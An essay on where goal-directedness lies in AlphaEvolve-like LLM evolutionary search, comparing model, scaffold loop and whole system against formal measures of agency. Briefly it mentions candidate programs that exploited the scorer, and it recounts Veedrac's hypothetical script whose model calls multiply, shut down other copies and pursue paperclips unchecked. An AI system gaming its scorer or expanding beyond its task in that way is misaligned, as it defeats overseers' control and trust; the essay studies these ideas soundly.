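Gideoni and colleagues then changed the problem instead of the search. For the uncertainty inequality, a problem in Fourier analysis, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. They rewrote the scorer so that the problem was easier to optimize and covered a larger class of functions. With the new version, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all reached 0.3482 for the same $20. Reformulating the problem improved the bound roughly 20 times as much as searching the old version had.

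If we locate agency in whatever makes the most difference to the result, then here it belongs to the people who decided how to pose the problem, not to the loop or the model. The choice of search method made no difference to the bound, and the model stayed the same while the scorer, which people wrote, changed.

### Counting tokens instead of programs

A fair comparison also requires a suitable measure of effort. Researchers usually give each method the same number of candidate programs, but the loop processes more text per candidate because each prompt contains earlier programs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured the difference in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Evolutionary systems used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens per candidate, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for independent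 sampling, an average ratio of about six to one.

The study ran each of three evolutionary systems 40 times on each of five tasks. Two of the tasks were mathematical, circle packing and the Heilbronn problem, and three came from computer systems engineering. For each task, the study also drew 8,000 independent samples from the same model. It compared the best scores at equal numbers of tokens, after removing programs that had exploited the scorer.

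Evolution was ahead by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 pairings of a system with a task, and slightly behind in one. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it was ahead by 23% to 28%. This fits Gideoni and colleagues' results, in which sequential sampling did clearly better than independent sampling on the same problem.

Evolution's average advantage over independent sampling was 9% at equal numbers of programs and 7% at equal tokens, so token use accounts for only part of the advantage. On most of these tasks, the advantage was small even before adjusting for tokens. The comparison stops when the independent samples run out. By then sampling had nearly stopped improving, while evolution was still getting better, so Oved and colleagues describe their margins as lower bounds.

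The task seems to matter more than the choice of evolutionary system. According to Oved and colleagues, editing a good program for the Heilbronn problem keeps improving it over many rounds. On the other tasks, starting from scratch works almost as well and uses far fewer resources.

More attempts can make sampling much more likely to succeed. If one independent sample has a chance *p* of reaching a certain score, the chance that at least one of *N* samples reaches it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is 1 in 2,000, increasing the number of samples sixfold, from 1,000 to 6,000, raises the chance of success from about 39% to about 95%.

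Suppose that a good program needs three separate improvements, and that the model finds each one in 1 of 100 attempts. Only one fresh sample in a million has all three. A loop that keeps each improvement needs about 100 attempts for each, or 300 in total. Even if each attempt takes six times as much compute as a fresh sample, the loop uses hundreds of times less compute overall, provided that the scorer rewards each improvement separately.

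With a stronger model, sampling can instead take less compute than the loop, because the model can make several improvements in one answer. If the model gets each of the three improvements right half the time, one in eight fresh samples has all three, on average. The loop needs about six attempts, which take as much compute as 36 samples.

This would explain why FunSearch depended so heavily on its loop, why newer models often do nearly as well without one, and why the loop still helps on some problems. AlphaEvolve's program for finding faster matrix multiplication methods took 15 successive changes, which is a lot for any model to get right in one attempt. Novikov and colleagues' own test, in which AlphaEvolve did worse without its loop, compared the versions by share of the computing budget, so the objection to counting programs may not apply to it.

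### Building on one program

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, found that building on earlier work helped a great deal on 40 programming contest problems when the model revised a single program. Each method used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had 600,000 tokens per problem, at a cost of about four dollars.

In the simplest form of revision, the model writes a program, sees how it performed on test cases, and revises it over six turns before starting again. On a rating scale for programming contests, this method scored 133 points above independent sampling and 158 points above the researchers' own adaptation of ShinkaEvolve, which did slightly worse than independent sampling.

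The number of programs tested doesn't explain the order. Independent sampling tested 96 programs per problem, revision 54, and ShinkaEvolve 27. ShinkaEvolve tested fewer because its prompts included programs from its archive, which used up tokens, but it also gained less from each program it tested. Even with twice the tokens, it scored lower than FlashEvolve, a more elaborate revision method designed by Xu and colleagues.

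The advantage over independent sampling is less certain on other problems. On ten more recent contests, simple revision scored slightly below independent sampling, and FlashEvolve scored only slightly above it. Much of FlashEvolve's lead on the original 40 problems also came from the ten that the researchers had used to develop it, where it led by 260 points, compared with 67 on the other 30.

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, make a stronger claim for building on one program. Their method keeps only the best program so far, with no archive and no attempt to preserve variety. In its main version, it asks the model for 512 separate edits to that program, tests them all, and replaces the program with the best edit if that edit scores at least as well.

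Hill Sampling reached 2.635983 on the 26-circle problem, against AlphaEvolve's 2.635863, in under five hours on eight GPUs. Beck and colleagues report this as the best result of any published method. They also beat AlphaEvolve's result on Erdős's minimum overlap problem, though not the best known one. They found no significant advantage on that problem from adding archives, diversity rules, separate populations or the output from running the code.

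Hill Sampling is also some evidence against attributing better results to stronger models. It used open models with only 20 to 32 billion parameters, and the one that beat AlphaEvolve at circle packing had 20 billion. Parameter count is only a rough guide to ability, since newer small models can outperform older large ones. Even so, a modest model with a very simple loop can sometimes match a much more elaborate system.

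The method failed on the problem about sums and differences of sets, where it reached about 96% of AlphaEvolve's score and no method did significantly better than the others. It probably failed because the starting code searched only integers below 250, while the best known sets contain much larger numbers, potentially in the millions. Hill Sampling reached 99% in a separate run with a different model, no starting code and a note about the size of these sets. As with the uncertainty inequality, the search depended heavily on how people had set up the problem.

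The two papers disagree about how much it helps to start from the best program. Hill Sampling relies entirely on this, whereas Xu and colleagues found no clear gain from it when the model was already revising its own programs. The difference may come from the tasks, since contest programs have to work on hidden test cases, while a packing only has to set a record once.

The details of a more complicated loop can matter too. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source evolutionary system that beat ShinkaEvolve and one other system on six of nine problems under matched conditions. So there is good evidence that much of the usual loop is unnecessary, but less evidence that all loops work equally well.

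### What independent sampling still needs

Independent sampling removes most of the outer loop but still relies on a scorer that people wrote. If the model reaches a certain result once in 2,000 attempts, the scorer has to find that one program among the 2,000. The model doesn't do this, because each call is separate and receives no information about which program was best. Without the scorer, a person would have no easy way to choose between the programs.

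The experiments therefore show that building on earlier candidates often adds little, but not that the model could make these discoveries without the scorer. Hill Sampling provides even less support for that claim, since it uses the scorer in every round to choose what the model works on next.

If thousands of unconnected attempts often do nearly as well as a search run by an outer loop, the loop's persistence matters less than it seemed, which weakens the scaffold view's strongest point. But unconnected attempts are also a strange kind of agent, because at most the model pursues the goal thousands of times, briefly, with no memory of earlier attempts.

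Removing the loop also changes how the goal reaches the model. Suppose someone mistakenly sets up the five-circle problem so that the statement asks for the smallest circle to be as large as possible, but the scorer adds up the radii. With independent sampling, the model would probably propose packings close to five equal circles of radius 0.207, for a total of 1.036. The scorer could only choose among these, so the result would mostly follow the statement. With a loop, packings with larger totals would keep becoming parents, and the model would see their scores. The result would then follow the scorer, as the search would probably drift towards the packing with a total of 1.1036.

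So the less a search builds on earlier candidates, the more its result depends on the goal in the model's prompt. This supports the view that the agency belongs to the model better than the experiments do, although a person still wrote the prompt.

Whether AlphaEvolve's model has a goal is also a separate question from where the system's ability comes from. A translator and a dictionary both supply knowledge of a language, but only the translator uses it to achieve something for a client. A translation would get worse without either of them, so the drop in quality doesn't show which one has a goal. For the same reason, we can't learn whether the model has a goal by measuring how much of AlphaEvolve's result depends on it.

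A more direct test is how the model responds to obstacles. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, Matt's opponent calls a system a consequentialist if it keeps working towards a result despite obstacles it has never met before. Xu and colleagues provide a little evidence on this. When a program failed some of its test cases, the model completely fixed it on the next turn 52% of the time if it saw detailed results and error messages, and 36% of the time if it saw only the number of valid cases and the total score. The model clearly uses information about what went wrong, but fixing a program from an error message is a very familiar task for a model trained on code, so this falls well short of the opponent's standard.

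## The view that the whole system is the agent

A third view attributes the goal to AlphaEvolve as a whole. In its search for a faster way to multiply matrices, 15 successive changes led to the winning program. They altered how the search starts, added random noise, and introduced a penalty that pushes numbers towards integers or half-integers. The model kept no memory between calls, and the loop kept the same aim throughout but wrote none of the changes. Perhaps only the model and the loop together pursued the result.

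### A goal that no part has

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, a system can have a goal that its parts lack. An actor-critic system is a simple example. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. The actor maximizes the critic's prediction and the critic minimizes its own prediction error, so neither has the system's goal of maximizing reward.

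Suppose there are two levers, which give rewards of 3 and 5. If the critic at first predicts 4 and 2, the actor pulls the first lever. Once the critic has learned both rewards, the actor pulls the second. If someone then swaps the rewards, the critic's predictions change, and so does the actor's choice. Together, the actor and critic behave just like a single agent that seeks reward.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, give a formal test for this. They compare a detailed causal model of the parts, with variables V, to a simpler model containing a single agent, with variables W. One rule, τ, translates values of V into values of W. Another, ω, translates a change *y* in the parts into a change in the simpler model. The simpler model is valid if, for every change *y* that ω covers,

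P(τ(V); *y*) = P(W; ω(*y*)),

where the semicolon means "after making this change". In other words, it has to predict correctly how the whole responds when someone interferes with the parts. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a one-step actor-critic system passes, with the reward as the single agent's goal.

Anything can pass this test alone, because anything can be described as an agent that values every outcome equally. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose behaviour changes when other parts of the model work differently. They prove that, under certain technical conditions, a whole can't be a non-trivial agent unless at least one of its parts sometimes changes how it works in response to changes elsewhere.

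They don't apply the test to AlphaEvolve, but this result suggests that a single turn of its loop is unlikely to be an agent, because the model's parameters and the loop's code stay the same whatever the scorer rewards. Over a whole run, the best program in the database does depend on the scorer, so if AlphaEvolve is an agent, it is one only over many turns.

### A script that calls the model

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) bases its argument on a story about a very capable language model that only answers questions. The model has no wants and no memory, and it can think for the equivalent of about ten seconds at a time. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short script.

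The script calls the model for a list of ideas. For each idea, it calls the model again for code to carry it out, then runs that code. Veedrac thinks we can explain this answer without a hidden motive, because the model only had to recognize that calling a language model would be useful for the task.

In the story, the user doesn't run the script, but Veedrac imagines what might have happened if they had. The script might have crashed, or placed a lot of orders. Or one call might have detected that the calls weren't coordinating and written code to fix that. Later programs might then have recorded their results in a database and shut down less organized copies, until a "civilization of programs" was pursuing paperclips, even though the model inside it was no smarter than before.

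The argument has four premises:

- A model can give very good answers without having a lasting goal.
- For some requests, a very good answer is a program that pursues the request by calling a model.
- A simple program can pursue an aim by calling a capable model many times, even if no single call pursues that aim for long.
- Somebody runs the program.

The conclusion that the whole system has a goal depends on the claim about simple programs. If that claim were false, running the script would only produce many unconnected answers. Veedrac says the agent part of a system doesn't have to be the smart part and only has to "pump the optimality machine", where optimality means being extremely good at general tasks. The argument doesn't need the premise about what models write when it is applied to AlphaEvolve, because people wrote AlphaEvolve's loop.

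The story relies on this claim more than it supports it. The script never counts the paperclips, so it has no way to measure whether an idea worked, and it tries each idea only once. The printed script also misspells the variable that holds each idea, so the second round of calls would never receive the ideas, and nothing in the script would detect the mistake. The coordination and record-keeping come from later calls that Veedrac imagines going well.

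AlphaEvolve is better evidence than the script because its loop also has a scorer that measures each attempt and a database that keeps the good ones. With these additions, a simple program directs thousands of short calls towards one result, at least on problems where building on earlier work helps.

Veedrac also qualifies the claim that the model has no goals, saying that its decision to write the script contained "some core shards of consequentialism" because it considered what the program would do and how that related to its answer. Someone who thinks the agency belongs to the model could say that this brief planning gave the script its direction. The whole-system view can accept this, as long as the lasting pursuit of the goal belongs to no single part.

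### The model as a processor

*Scaffolded LLMs as natural language computers* (Millidge, 2023) compares a language model and its scaffold to a computer that works on text instead of bits. The model is the processor, the prompt is the working memory, an external database is the disk, and the scaffold is the program. In AlphaEvolve, the program database would be the disk and the outer loop the program.

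On this account, asking whether the proposing model has the goal is like asking whether the processor in a chess computer is trying to win. The processor runs whatever program someone loads, but the program can't play chess without a processor. The chess player is the running program together with the processor. Models are also replaceable in Google Cloud's version of AlphaEvolve, where the default model changed three times between June and October 2026 and customers can choose others.

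Millidge also explains that long chains of model calls are difficult because language models are much less reliable than processors, so errors build up unless something corrects them. In AlphaEvolve, the scorer provides much of this correction. Novikov and colleagues say that scoring programs by running them largely avoids models making things up, which lets the search continue for many steps.

A reader commenting on *Scaffolded LLMs*, an essay about the risks of such systems, rejects this emphasis on the model. The reader argues that these systems are programs that call a language model for some steps, much as ordinary programs constantly make requests to the operating system, known as system calls. Nobody describes an ordinary program as a "scaffolded system call". If this is right, the goal belongs to the program, as the scaffold view holds.

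The model contributes more than "happen to" suggests. Two working processors give the same result from the same program, so we can usually ignore the processor when we explain the result. Two language models propose different edits, and FunSearch did worse when random changes replaced the model's edits. Millidge notes that, unlike a processor instruction, even a simple request such as summarizing a text has many valid results. AlphaEvolve's program fixes the aim and the order of operations but leaves most of the mathematics open.

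*Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* (Bagiński, 2026) offers a comparison from biology that fits better. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguishes three kinds of reproducer. A bacterium reproduces by itself, a multicellular organism consists of cells that can also reproduce, and a virus reproduces only by using a cell's machinery. Bagiński defines a scaffolded agent by analogy with the virus, as something that achieves its goals only by relying on "agentic machinery" that is not its own. The term is confusing because here the goal needs scaffolding, whereas people usually speak of scaffolding around the model.

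AlphaEvolve's loop is like the virus in this comparison. It has a criterion and a place to plug in a model, but it can't find a model itself. Bagiński contrasts this with a person using a hammer, who can also think of other tools and get them. Bagiński isn't sure that a scaffolded agent should be called an agent, and suggests "optimizer" as a weaker term for something that reaches a goal despite a limited range of obstacles.

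### Firms and their directors

People already attribute goals to some wholes, such as firms. The philosopher Christian List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is more than shorthand for what its managers, board members or shareholders intend. Economists and political scientists can't explain the behaviour of some organized groups without treating them as agents. If we need to attribute a property to something to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to believe it has that property. So we have a provisional reason to believe that these groups are agents.

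According to List, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. The pedestrians on a street at some moment don't qualify as a group agent, since treating them as one explains nothing. Workers on strike don't qualify either, because the agency remains with the individuals even though they act together.

Whether a group behaves like an agent can depend on how it combines its members' preferences, as Jørgensen and colleagues found in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. The citizens voted on how much their countries would pollute. The researchers changed individual citizens' preferences, then tried to predict pollution by treating each country as one agent. When the median vote decided, the errors were 89% smaller than those from always predicting the original pollution levels. When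 a randomly chosen citizen decided, the errors were 9% larger.

A whole system can also lack a goal even when its parts have goals. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes language agents, which keep their beliefs, desires and plans in text files that the scaffold passes to a model. In one simulated town, every character is such an agent, with goals in its backstory. *Scaffolded LLMs* points out that we could count the town as one system, but nothing in the description gives the town a goal.

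AlphaEvolve persists much as a firm does. A firm continues to seek profit when its directors are replaced, and AlphaEvolve's search continues when individual calls to the model end. But directors remember earlier meetings and can vote to change the firm's aims, while the proposing model can't change the scorer.

It is also less clear that we need a goal to explain what AlphaEvolve does. A firm is too complicated to explain employee by employee, but AlphaEvolve's loop has only a few operations, which a programmer could list. We can quickly and accurately predict what it will do with a new scorer by assuming it aims for a high score, but someone who had read the code could make the same prediction without mentioning aims. By List's argument, AlphaEvolve is a borderline case at best. Not everyone accepts that even groups of people can be agents. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization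 of Individuals*, contrasts group agents with individuals who synchronize their intentions, and asks whether groups really exist.

### Natural selection and markets

The whole-system view risks counting far too many things as agents. If persisting and selecting are enough to make a system an agent, then natural selection is one. Georgiev and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve's loop as one that "mimics natural selection". Markets would qualify too. When wheat is scarce, its price rises, farmers plant more and the supply recovers, without anyone having planned the recovery.

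A defender of this view could accept that natural selection is also an agent. Veedrac counts evolution as one layer of optimization, alongside individuals, companies and countries. But calling AlphaEvolve an agent would then tell us little about it.

The other option is to require more of an agent than persistence and selection. Three plausible conditions are that the agent represents its goal, repairs failures and resists disturbance.

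| | Natural selection | A market | A firm | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Represents its goal | No | No, although prices carry information about scarcity | Yes, in plans and targets | Yes, in the scorer and the problem statement |
| Repairs failures | Removes harmful variants | Replaces failed businesses | Yes, including badly chosen targets | Replaces bad programs, but can't fix a bad scorer |
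| Resists disturbance | Populations often recover | Supply often recovers | Can prepare for trouble in advance | Recovers from bad edits, but not from most interruptions |

AlphaEvolve clearly meets the first condition. Its scorer applies an explicit rule for success to each new program, and the problem statement describes the goal to the model. In natural selection, some animals leave more offspring than others, but the process contains no explicit rule for success and no description of a goal.

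This makes AlphaEvolve more like the gardener who keeps seed from the tallest plants. But we would say that the goal belongs to the gardener, not the garden. To defend the whole-system view, one has to argue that this changes when the gardener writes down the rule, sets up a machine to apply it and goes home. It does change somewhat, because the machine would keep selecting for height even if the gardener came to prefer short plants.

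AlphaEvolve only partly meets the second condition. It passes over faulty programs and builds on better ones, but even this depends on the customer's code. Google Cloud advises customers to stop any program that runs for more than 30 minutes and submit a severe penalty score, such as −100,000, with a note that can help the model with later edits. The system does much less about failures of the run itself. A run pauses after a few hours of inactivity until somebody resumes it, and serious errors, such as a corrupted data store, end it. If the scorer is wrong, people have to notice and correct it.

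The whole system resists some kinds of disturbance better than others. AlphaEvolve performs well from poor starting points. Novikov and colleagues started it from simple or random constructions on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and found a better one on about 20%. Bad edits also do little harm, because the better programs remain in the database.

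AlphaEvolve handles problems outside the search poorly. If a safety filter blocks the model's output, the customer's machines may wait indefinitely for new programs. AlphaEvolve also does nothing to avoid being stopped. A run ends after at most 100,000 programs or seven days, even if the score is still rising.

Repairing failures and resisting disturbance don't distinguish AlphaEvolve very well from natural selection, because populations also lose harmful mutations and recover from disasters. The answer to the objection therefore depends mostly on representation, which the scaffold provides.

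A defender could instead count the mathematicians as part of the system. They restart failed runs and rewrite bad scorers, so the larger system easily meets all three conditions. But the mathematicians had the goal before they started the search, so we would expect a system that includes them to be goal-directed. Without them, AlphaEvolve is better described as an "optimizer", in Bagiński's sense, than as an "agent", unless something else, such as a team of AI agents, takes over their work.

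## The view that the answer depends on the definition of a goal

The three views so far disagree partly because their proponents look for different things: what sets the direction of the search, where the ability comes from, or what keeps pursuing a result. According to a fourth view, "where is the goal?" has no answer until somebody chooses a test. Researchers have proposed several formal tests, and they give different answers for the same system.

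### The intentional stance

Most of these tests start from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and the thing's physical makeup. The design stance uses knowledge of how it works and what it is for. The intentional stance treats it as a rational agent that will do whatever makes sense given its beliefs and desires. For Dennett, we are justified in saying that something has goals when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

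Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. The first is a falling stone. Newton's laws predict the curve it follows, but a desire to reach the ground doesn't. The second, a thermostat, is a borderline case, because the mechanical rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third is a game-playing computer. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, includes a neural network that can pick strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

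### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice of stance into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues with occasional mistakes. Let *M*_d be the probability that all the device descriptions together give to the observed behaviour, and *M*_a the probability that the agent descriptions give to it. If the two kinds of system are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

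P(agent | behaviour) = *M*_a / (*M*_a + *M*_d).

They tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to one balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 that it was a device. A triangle that followed the walls was also classed as a device, because a rule for turning at each wall explains its path more simply than a goal of avoiding walls does.

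None of the papers on these tests covers AlphaEvolve, so applying the tests to it takes some judgement. A single call to the proposing model resembles AlphaGo's network, because nobody could write down a short rule for its edits, but "it is trying to improve the packing" predicts many of them. One edit may be too little evidence of a goal, though a few hundred would probably be enough. The outer loop without the model is more like the thermostat, because a description of how it scores, stores and selects programs is about as short as "it wants a high score".

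The system as a whole should count as an agent, since a mechanical description of it has to include the model. But Orseau and colleagues say the result depends on what the observer already knows. For an observer who could already predict the model's edits well, "a simple loop that calls this model" would be a short description of the system as a device.

### Would the system adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't trying to block it and doesn't meet this definition, because the rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

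In the main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares, and there is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. If someone reduces this to 10% and the mouse has a chance to learn about it, the mouse starts going left. Ice on the floor sometimes makes the mouse slide the wrong way, so the mouse would adapt to a change in the ice too. In a further experiment, the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

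A thermostat fails this test because it would keep switching on the heater in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it passes, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, where the trained policy fails because it is frozen but the training process passes.

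AlphaEvolve's outer loop fails the test in the same way as the thermostat. It favours high-scoring programs as parents and would keep doing so even if low-scoring parents began to produce better children. A full run passes, because a different scorer leads to a different final program. The run is like the process that designed the thermostat, and the final program is like the thermostat itself.

By the test in the ice experiment, the run's goal is the score, and the packing is only a means to it. If the score no longer depended on the circles, selection would stop favouring any arrangement of them.

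A single model call is harder to classify. After a change to the scorer, the model would propose the same edits unless the change appeared in its prompt. But Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people usually adapt once they hear that their actions have new effects, and a prompt can inform a language model in much the same way. If the prompt explained that the scorer now rewarded small circles, the model would probably propose small circles. Whether this counts as adaptation depends on whether we treat the prompt as information about the world or as just another input to a fixed rule.

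### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a number. They compare two predictions of what a system will do. One assumes that it is trying to maximize some utility function *U*, with whatever level of competence fits best. The other assumes that it picks its actions at random. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the advantage of the first prediction over the second:

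MEG_*U*(π) = max_π′ E_π[ Σ ( log π′(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual policy, and E_π is an average over what the system does. The sum runs over its decisions. In each decision, the system has information *s* and takes option *d* out of *n* options. The policies π′ are hypothetical, with one for each level of success at *U*, and each is as random as that level allows.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best hypothetical policy also does so 80% of the time, and its average log-probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50. A coin flip gives log 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, about 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have the maximum MEG of about 0.69.

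MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero for any utility function that the system's decisions can't affect. MEG also tends to be lower for easy goals, since achieving an easy goal is weak evidence of trying to. In one experiment, the MEG of an optimal policy fell from 37.8 to 16.8 when the target grew from one square along each edge to three.

AlphaEvolve's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) depends heavily on which part of the system we measure and which utility function we use. The outer loop's choice of parent has a high MEG if the utility is the chosen parent's score, but zero MEG if the utility is the best score at the end of the run, because choosing a parent has no effect without a model to write edits. The whole system should have a high MEG for the final score, since random programs would almost never pack circles well. A model call should have a moderate or high MEG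 for the goal in its prompt. Measuring a model against the text it writes isn't useful, because with enough possible utility functions, any fixed behaviour is perfectly directed towards its own actions.

Another of their theorems conflicts with the adaptation test. If a system affects a target only through an intermediate variable, its MEG for that variable is at least as high as its MEG for the target. AlphaEvolve's programs affect the score only through the packing. So by this measure the system is at least as goal-directed towards the packing as towards the score, even though the packing was only a means under the adaptation test.

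### Performance compared with ability

A system might fail at a task because it can't do it or because it isn't trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by asking how much of its ability a system uses:

GD = (E[*R*_π] − E[*R*_0]) / (E[*R*_max] − E[*R*_0]).

*R*_π is the system's performance, *R*_0 is the performance of random actions, and *R*_max is the best possible performance for a system with the same abilities. A result of 1 means the system makes full use of its abilities, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative result means it does worse than chance.

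Suppose random edits to a packing program improve it 10% of the time. We test separately how well a model calculates the gaps between circles and how well it writes code, and conclude that 90% of its edits should be improvements, but only 70% are. Its goal-directedness is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. A weaker model whose abilities allow only 50%, and which achieves 50%, has a goal-directedness of 1, even though fewer of its edits are improvements.

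Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025 on tasks such as building the tallest possible tower from two of up to five blocks. The models could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement had a random error. Models measured repeatedly when their only task was to estimate a block's height, but every model took significantly fewer measurements when the estimate was one step in a larger task. Most also built worse towers than their abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, which suggests that the measure of goal-directedness captures a stable property of each model. Telling one model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

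These models are old now, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones would score. The method also measures only how hard a model works towards the goal in its prompt, so it could miss a different goal that the model acquired in training.

The test suits a single AlphaEvolve call well. In the circle-packing example, a model that can calculate the radius of the central circle when asked, but only guesses it in an edit, isn't using its full ability. We learn almost nothing about the outer loop from the test, because a fixed procedure has no unused ability and so automatically scores 1 if it beats chance at all. For the whole system, we would need to use separate tests of its parts to estimate how well a run could have gone, which would be hard for a search involving thousands of edits.

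### Reversing the scorer

A thought experiment shows how much these answers can differ. Suppose we reverse the sign of the scorer in the five-circle problem, so that it returns minus the sum of the radii, but keep the instruction to find the largest sum in the problem statement. The scorer still rejects overlapping circles. The best possible score is now 0, for an empty square.

The initial program, with four circles of radius 0.25, scores −1.0. The edit that adds a fifth circle in the gap, originally the best of the three, now scores −1.1036. The edit that shrinks the corner circles scores −1.0877, and the edit with overlapping circles fails as before. The initial program still has the highest score.

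If the model follows the statement, it will continue to propose larger packings, and the loop will favour its failures. The search might then drift slowly towards smaller circles as the model makes mistakes. But if the model infers from the scores in its prompt that smaller circles do better, and acts on this, it will soon start deleting circles. With independent sampling, the scorer would select the worst of the model's valid packings.

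Now suppose we restore the scorer and reverse the statement, so that the model receives a request for the smallest possible sum. If the model follows the request, it removes or shrinks circles, and the loop ranks the initial program above the new ones. Progress towards a larger sum would come only from mistakes, or from the model following the scores instead of the statement.

If we hide the scores from the model, reversing the scorer changes nothing about a single call, while reversing the statement reverses what the call tries to do. The outer loop's aim reverses only when we reverse the scorer. Either reversal alone mostly stops the whole system from making progress, but if we reverse both, it heads efficiently for the empty square. So the system pursues a single goal effectively only while the statement and the scorer agree, which they normally do because the same person approves both.

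The formal measures also give different results. Suppose reversing the scores doesn't change the model's behavior, and it enlarges the circles 80% of the time when it could either enlarge or shrink them. By the same arithmetic as for the mouse, its MEG is 0.19 for both the original and the reversed score, because MEG is as high for reliably doing badly at something as for reliably doing well. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version, which would give −0.19 for the reversed score. The measure that Everitt and colleagues use is already signed, and it would be negative for the reversed score because the model's edits would do worse than random ones.

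| Test | One model call | Outer loop without the model | Whole system over a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent or device (Orseau and colleagues) | Agent, given enough edits to judge by | Borderline, like a thermostat | Agent, unless the observer can already predict the model |
| Adaptation (Kenton and colleagues) | Only if being told in the prompt counts | Fails, but passes together with its programmers | Passes, with the score as its goal |
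| Prediction (MacDermott and colleagues) | Moderate or high for the stated goal | High for the parent's score, zero for the final score | High for the score, and at least as high for the packing |
| Use of ability (Everitt and colleagues) | Measurable for the stated goal | Uninformative | Defined in principle, but hard to estimate |

### The sceptical argument

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a measurement shows how well a system fits the framework we use to describe it, and doesn't reveal a goal inside the system.

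Some of their objections concern details that better definitions could fix. For example, if a mouse is looking for cheese in a grid that contains none, every path is equally good, so searching looks the same as wandering. MEG is then zero, even if the mouse badly wants cheese. MacDermott and colleagues partly anticipate this when they say that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't show that it is absent.

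A deeper objection is that the same behaviour can fit several descriptions of a goal, some more specific than others. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. In an ordinary AlphaEvolve run, "maximize the score", "pack the circles well" and "do what the prompt asks" lead to the same behaviour, so no amount of watching the run will show which description is right.

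Looking inside the system may not settle the question either. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that different systems can pursue the same goal by completely different internal means, and that part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may have learned to look for something yellow without being aware that it is looking for cheese. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is fairly weak evidence, since raw weights are only one place to look, and Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had more success with a model's internal activations.

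Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research that found that mouse brains track progress through a task without needing to represent the specific goal. AlphaEvolve's database similarly records scores but nothing about what the best packing looks like. Rajcic and Søgaard would study how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with many agents, rather than search for a goal inside a system.

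Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, make the general point in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* without the scepticism about measurement. They start from a standard definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these depends on a choice by the observer. For AlphaEvolve, one choice is whether the scorer lies inside the boundary. If it does, reversing the scorer gives the system a new goal; otherwise, reversing it changes the system's surroundings. Their argument is purely philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

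*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. If so, whether a system is an agent would be something we decide rather than discover.

### Relative but still useful

The best reply is that a measurement can depend on a frame of reference without being a matter of opinion. A passenger walking through a moving train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground. Anyone who measures relative to the ground will get the same answer, even though neither speed is the true one.

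The result of a test for goal-directedness can depend on where we draw the system's boundary. If we test one model call, we can predict that reversing a scorer hidden from the model won't change the call's edits. If we test the whole run, we can predict that the reversal will change the final program. Both predictions can be right, and anyone with access to the system could check them.

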